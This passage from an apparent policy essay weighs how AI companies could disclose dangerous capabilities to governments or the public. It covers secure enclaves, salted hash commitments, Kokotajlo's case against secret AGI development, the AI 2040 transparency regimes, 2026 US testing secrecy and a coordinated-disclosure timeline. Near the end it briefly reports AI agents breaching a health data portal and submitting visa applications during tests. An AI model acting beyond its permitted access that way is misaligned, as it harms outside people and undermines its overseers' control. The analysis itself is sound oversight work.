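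The embedded evaluators do not yet serve as a repository. They mostly study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, and no government hired them to forecast capabilities. Some also have business ties to the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group. An evaluator that depends on a company for income may be tempted to distort a forecast just as the company would. A regulator would do better to send its own staff, or to pay the evaluators itself and require them to report to it.

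### Calculating without seeing the inputs

*Secure computation* lets people calculate something together without showing one another their information. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both send their balances to a program that names the richer one and then deletes everything.

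The millionaires need to know that the computer is running the program they agreed to use and that its owner can't see the data they send. A *secure enclave*, a protected environment on a specially designed chip, provides both assurances. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and signs a cryptographic summary of the software running there. Each millionaire can check this summary against the agreed program before sending anything.

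Five AI companies could each send a forecast to an enclave that answered only one question, such as how many of them see at least a 50 percent chance that a model will be able to find serious software flaws by June. Officials might learn that the answer was three, and the enclave would delete the individual forecasts. The number of questions would have to be limited, because officials who also asked about 51 percent, 52 percent and so on could work out all five forecasts, though not which company had made each one.

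Google has tried enclaves on a harder problem, letting outside evaluators test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

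The same method might eventually let an evaluator built on Claude read OpenAI's code without exposing Claude's weights to OpenAI or the code to Anthropic. The pilot was much simpler, running one small model on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. Users of an enclave must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude against them.

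The overhead depends on the hardware. Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5 percent for their type of enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. Running a model on it cost 2.2 times as much as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on graphics chips. Comparing five probabilities takes almost no computing power, so neither figure matters here. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

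Officials can't use an enclave to check whether a company has entered an honest forecast. They would still need inspectors for that, and a way to prove later what the company had predicted.

### Publishing a fingerprint first

A company can keep a forecast secret now and still prove later what it predicted. It puts the forecast through a *hash function*, a program that turns any text into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to turn a fingerprint from a good hash function back into the text. The company publishes the fingerprint immediately and the forecast later, and anyone can then check that they match.

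Anthropic did something similar with the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*, it used a hash function called SHA-3 to publish cryptographic commitments for flaws that still had no fix. This would let Anthropic prove later that it had known about a flaw, without helping attackers exploit it in the meantime.

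A forecast is much easier to guess than the description of a software flaw. If the hidden text is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there are only 101 possibilities. An attacker can run all of them through the hash function in a fraction of a second and see which fingerprint matches. Adding a date within the next year raises the number to 101 × 365 = 36,865, which a computer can also check almost immediately.

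The company therefore needs to add a *salt*, a long random number that it keeps secret until it publishes the forecast. A salt of 256 random binary digits has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, far too many for any computer to try. The company must use a new salt for every forecast, because publishing a forecast reveals its salt. If other forecasts used the same salt, an attacker would again need only 101 guesses for each of them.

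A salt doesn't stop the company from cheating. The company could publish 101 fingerprints, one for each percentage from 0 to 100, and later reveal only the one that made it look best. The regulator should accept only one fingerprint per question and require the company to reveal every forecast on an agreed date.

Defenders can't prepare for an attack from a fingerprint alone, so officials would still have to see some forecasts early. An inspector could read the forecast and its evidence at the company, check that the fingerprint matches, and leave with only the fingerprint. If the forecast was worrying, the inspector could send a short warning to the agency that needed it. A thief who broke into the central office would find a list of fingerprints and the few warnings that officials had not yet deleted.

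## Should the public be told as well as the government?

Inspectors and fingerprints would let officials learn what an AI company expects to build without anyone else finding out. Some people think only officials should be told. Others want companies to tell the public what their best internal models can do and why they believe those models are safe. Neither side wants to publish model weights or lists of unfixed software flaws.

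### The case for telling only the government

Warning the government privately gives defenders time to act before thieves and other criminals learn what a model can do. Suppose a company finds in March that its unreleased model, due for release in June, can break into hospital networks. If it tells only 20 officials, they have three months to get manufacturers to fix the vulnerable products before criminals hear about the capability.

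Rivals also learn less from a private briefing, and companies may be more open with officials than with the public, because a public admission could be used in a lawsuit or affect their share price.

The US government acted on early access several times in 2026. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Officials could do this without publishing anything that would help an attacker. But outsiders, including the security experts who objected, couldn't tell whether the danger had justified the controls.

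Telling only the government also relies on officials to pass the warning on. A hospital can't respond to a forecast by replacing its old software if officials don't share the forecast.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo imagines a company that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects its leaders to keep it secret for months while they use it to build stronger systems. A few dozen employees would judge whether the AI was trustworthy. Company executives and a few people from the US executive branch would read the employees' reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

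These people would have reasons to prefer an answer that let them keep the existing AI. Redesigning it so that people could monitor its thoughts might take a lot of time and money and produce a weaker system, and the military might want to use the one it already has. Outside experts could challenge the decision, but Kokotajlo expects the White House to invite very few because each one could leak information.

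He also thinks that telling the government can make secrecy harder to break. An employee who reveals a project the President doesn't know about may get it stopped. But if the President already supports the project, he may see the employee as a traitor, and his officials can help the company discredit what the employee says.

Even if the AI worked exactly as its makers intended, it would give them extraordinary power, which they could use to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a more ordinary temptation, in which leaders who fear a trial for their earlier recklessness ask the AI how to avoid one. A commenter on the essay doubted that publicity would help, expecting the government to seize the project anyway. The commenter added that no existing procedure could turn the wishes of all humanity into instructions for an AI. This is a good objection to the hope that openness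 would share power evenly, but it is weaker against Kokotajlo's more modest point that legislators, courts and voters can't resist an abuse of power they don't know about.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo expects China's government likewise to find out what American AI companies are doing, even if it can't get the weights or code. It would then learn little from a public statement about capabilities, and safety arguments wouldn't help it build anything.

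One famous case can't show how often spies succeed, although Dean's guess that five employees at a leading company are leaking secrets also supports the argument. But the argument applies only to powerful states. Criminals and small companies don't have agents inside OpenAI, so they would learn something new from a public announcement.

Kokotajlo proposes that once a model reaches an agreed score on certain benchmarks, its developer should keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. The developer would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. It would publish its safety case for comment and let employees criticise the case in public without asking permission.

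Kokotajlo thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into examining the models and safety cases. He doesn't explain how he got those numbers, and more reviewers don't necessarily produce better decisions, though METR's experience of working in secrecy suggests that small groups miss things. He says he is not confident in the overall argument and is less confident in the particular policies.

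### Would rivals catch up faster?

Other commenters asked how this transparency would help competitors. One pointed out that American companies don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Disclosing internal results would help rivals choose the right research and persuade investors to fund it. If outside researchers could use the models, rivals could also collect the models' answers for distillation.

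Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, so an official statement would mostly inform everyone else, who can otherwise dismiss the rumours as hype. The commenter thought the more important question was whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind.

The first commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on the size of the speed-up, which neither of them had measured. Release dates are poor evidence of its size. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later, but DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, and its staff could have learned from using o1 as well as from the announcement.

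Companies' dated research plans would be much better evidence. An evaluator with access to several companies could use the plans to check whether researchers changed direction in the weeks after a rival's announcement. If the companies that changed direction then caught up much faster than before, the commenter's worry would be justified. If most companies were already working on the same idea, Kokotajlo would be right that announcements matter little.

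The effect of model access is easier to test. DeepSeek made its smaller distilled models from about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. If each of Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers could request 1,000 answers, a rival would need all the answers allowed to 800 researchers to collect that many. Someone could train small models on the answers from 1, 10 and 100 accounts and measure how much each model improved. If 10 accounts were enough to copy a valuable skill, the limit per researcher would have to be much lower.

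The first commenter also suggested having people, with help from AI, check about 0.1 percent of the conversations, or 10,000 of the 10 million answers. A researcher who misused all 1,000 answers would have about a 63 percent chance of being caught by a random check, but one who asked a single dangerous question would have only a 0.1 percent chance. Random checks could therefore discourage copying, but automatic filters would have to stop someone who needed only one answer about a biological weapon.

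The effect on safety spending is the hardest part to measure. Anthropic's reluctance to commit to SL4 on its own suggests that it would do somewhat more for safety if it had a larger lead. Comparing a company's spending records with the size of its lead over several years would be more convincing than relying on its stated reasons. The first commenter put the chance that public pressure would do more harm than good for safety spending at between 2 and 20 percent.

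Another problem with voluntary disclosure is that if the most careful companies publish the most, reckless ones can learn from them without publishing anything themselves. A rule requiring every frontier developer to disclose would reduce this problem.

### The four regimes in AI 2040

The transparency section of AI 2040, a scenario and policy plan from July 2026, considers more openness than Kokotajlo's essay did. In its main proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development, and each has to check that the other is complying. The plan compares four regimes, all of which keep model weights safe from states and let ordinary people keep using frontier models. The last column gives the plan's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each regime.

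| Regime | What happens to the research | Who can examine the safety arguments | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and documentation become public; weights and much of the training data stay in the data centre | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers work at a guarded site, and auditors from both countries send out partly redacted reports | Auditors, and the public as far as the redactions allow | About 47% |
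| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay on the site and can't send information out | Only the people inside | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Governments ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power | Nobody needs to, since there are no new models | No new methods to leak |

The plan describes these estimates as very rough and says its writers aren't security experts. They would like security experts to make their own estimates, including of how quickly the methods would leak.

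The first figure is below 100 percent because some progress comes from better datasets, which would mostly stay hidden. The second is high because researchers go home and can remember what they worked on. If the figures are right, filtered transparency prevents only about 30 percent of the leakage that full publication would cause. Most of the remaining protection comes from confining the researchers, which few would accept.

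The missing time scale could change this comparison a lot. At the rate RAND reports, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls eightfold in two years, so a rival that received every method two years late would still be far behind.

The plan recommends total research transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. If officials can't share what they know, they can consult only experts who work for the companies they are trying to regulate. Sharing the information with rival companies would help, since each has a reason to report the others' recklessness, but they may all oppose industry-wide rules.

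Publishing methods would also change what companies want to invent. A company that expects a competitive advantage might now develop a way for models to reason that people can't read. If every rival received the method immediately, the company would lose the advantage and still have a model that was harder to monitor. But the authors admit that if a company could never keep results private, it might avoid safety research that could embarrass it.

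Plan A relies on a treaty for its main protection against leaked methods, which is to stop companies from developing so many new ones. No such treaty existed in 2026, so a rival could have used a published method in its next training run. Plan A therefore supports publishing safety arguments now more strongly than it supports publishing algorithms.

### Government-only disclosure in 2026

The Trump administration's system for testing new models came close to government-only disclosure, and officials kept the rules private as well as the results.

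On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test their new models before release. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (ARY News, 2026) reported that the page had disappeared from the department's website within a week, and that the reason was not immediately clear. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times in June, gave a partial explanation. People familiar with the matter said the White House was completing an executive order and had told CAISI, the testing centre, to remove the announcement in the meantime.

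Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The centre continued its tests privately. In November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The executive order, signed on 2 June, asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that three agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". A separate framework sets the terms of access, such as confidentiality and protection against disloyal insiders. Axios reported in *White House plans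 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that officials showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. People knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model only because Sam Altman chose to mention it.

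The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping the framework private. Classifying the benchmark is easier to explain. Hickok says it stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, and leaves the public no way to request the criteria or results.

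Critics came from across the political spectrum. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which often criticises large technology companies, said the public couldn't judge whether the benchmarks were any good. Companies that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, thinks it favours established companies.

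In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria for judging one. Without these, outsiders can't tell a careful approval from a political favour.

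That seems right. Developers could train a model to pass the test if they knew the questions, and exact passing scores might reveal what the government can defend against. Publishing a definition would reveal neither the questions nor the scores. The list of organisations with early access is a harder case, because the April breach of Mythos Preview came through a contractor. Officials could publish how they choose these organisations and wait until the model is released to name them.

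These events also give some support to Kokotajlo's fear of a small, conflicted circle. In April, the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither event shows that politics changed a test result, but the public would have no results to check if it had.

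### Which government?

In late September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and the developers were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. AISI's director replied that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested Astra before its release.

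Securing American systems first is a benefit if it takes a few days, but the US review can last up to 30 days before release. If the review takes the full 30 days and British testers can start only when it ends, they get the model on the same day as everyone else. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and the British government answered that no country could deal with these risks alone.

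The next American arrangements may not tell the public much more. Under the White House accord, outside auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's board, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported in December that the companies want those committees to meet by 31 January 2027. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, is considering mandatory incident reports. He stresses frank discussion between companies and the government in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Such discussion could improve official decisions without giving anyone else a way to check them.

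### Telling the public, but not everything or not yet

In 2024, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a simpler rule. A company would tell the public when it first observed an important new capability in one of its models, even if it had no plans to release the model. They also wanted companies to publish their safety cases and the goals they train their models to follow, and to protect whistleblowers.

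The announcement could be one sentence that reveals no training method, such as "Our newest internal model can do most of our engineers' research tasks without help." Telling the public suits a capability like automated AI research particularly well, because no software has to be repaired first. Legislators and outside experts are the people who need to prepare, and they can't do so in secret. Rivals would hear too, and the harm from that depends on how much it would speed them up, which is unresolved.

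Immediate publication is less suitable for findings about hacking or biological weapons, where defenders gain a lot from hearing first. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a problem tells a coordinator, who warns the people able to fix it, and the public hears later. Security researchers already use this process for software flaws, and in 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a similar one for dangerous AI capabilities.

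A third possibility is to publish reports on a fixed schedule, regardless of when models are released. Suppose a company reports every quarter on its best internal models, three months after the quarter ends. The public would learn about a new capability between three and six months after the company found it. If capabilities double every four months, the company's best models would by then be about 1.7 to 2.8 times as capable as the ones in the report.

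That delay would make the report much less useful to rivals and thieves, while still giving researchers and legislators a record of models that the company never released. But companies sometimes announce a model sooner, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a quarterly schedule could give them an excuse to be slower. A law should make the schedule a maximum delay and keep the existing requirement that companies publish a report when they release a model.

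### One dangerous capability, from discovery to publication

Suppose a company's testers find that an unreleased model can break into a common kind of remote-access device in 6 of 10 attempts, without human help. The model uses two previously unknown flaws, each in a different manufacturer's product. The *finder* here is the company, though it could have been an outside evaluator. The *coordinator* might be CISA, which already handles reports of software flaws. The *defenders* are the manufacturers and the organisations that use their devices.

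| Day | Who acts | What they do | What remains private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finder | Records the result and publishes a salted fingerprint of it | Everything else |
| 1 | Finder | Sends the coordinator the success rate, the products affected and how hard the testers tried | Weights, training methods and prompts |
| 5 | Coordinator | Sends an expert to repeat the test at the company | The expert's notes |
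| 6 | Coordinator | Gives each manufacturer the details of its own flaw, and tells hospitals and agencies to prepare for an urgent update | The other manufacturer's flaw; the developer's name |
| 30 | Manufacturers | Release their fixes on the same day | Technical details of the flaws |
| 30 | Coordinator | Announces that an AI model can break into this kind of device | The prompts and tools used |
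| 90 | Finder | Publishes the success rate, the testing method and its new safeguards | Anything that would still help an attacker |

The warning to hospitals on day 6 matters because a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. When attackers can build a working attack within hours, a hospital needs staff ready to install the update the day it appears. The general announcement comes the same day, so that smaller organisations the coordinator didn't contact also have a reason to hurry.

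The coordinator would have to protect a file that is very valuable for 30 days, and intruders broke into a CISA system in 2024. The coordinator could limit the damage from a breach by leaving the prompts with the company and deleting the details of the flaws once the fixes are out.

Repairing the two flaws doesn't remove the model's ability to find others. It may find two more next month, and there will always be a hospital that isn't ready. The deadline for telling the public has to be a fixed date, because a coordinator who is allowed to wait until defenders are safe can justify waiting forever.

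### Who can stop the delay becoming permanent?

In ordinary software security, whoever finds a flaw usually enforces the deadline for fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days before publishing the details. The manufacturer can't stop publication, so it has a strong reason to fix the flaw in time.

This works badly when an AI company finds a dangerous capability in its own model, because the company may be happy to keep quiet. An outside evaluator is in a better position if its contract lets it publish, but it can't enforce anything if it needs the company's permission to speak. For example, METR can publicly question the redactions that Anthropic requires.

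The coordinator may have its own reason to delay. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool. Attackers used the flaw in 2017 to spread the WannaCry software, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency that breaks into foreign computers may also want to keep quiet about what a new AI model can do. A civilian agency would be a better choice, and Representative Lori Trahan argues for civilian oversight of AI generally in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

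A law could make publication automatic on day 90 unless a named official signed an extension. The official would have to give a reason for each extension, which would expire after, say, 30 days. A legislative committee and an independent inspector would receive every extension, and a judge would have to approve any after the second. The public could at least see how many extensions were in force. Officials could still keep a dangerous detail secret for years, but they would have to justify doing so repeatedly to people outside their own office.

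If those checks fail, the public may still find out in other ways. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, and Australian officials disclosed the breach in September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete American visa applications during tests. In both cases, the public heard because an AI system had affected somebody outside the company. Outsiders can't see the effects of a capability that stays inside the company, so its disclosure depends on an employee, an evaluator or an official who has the right to speak.
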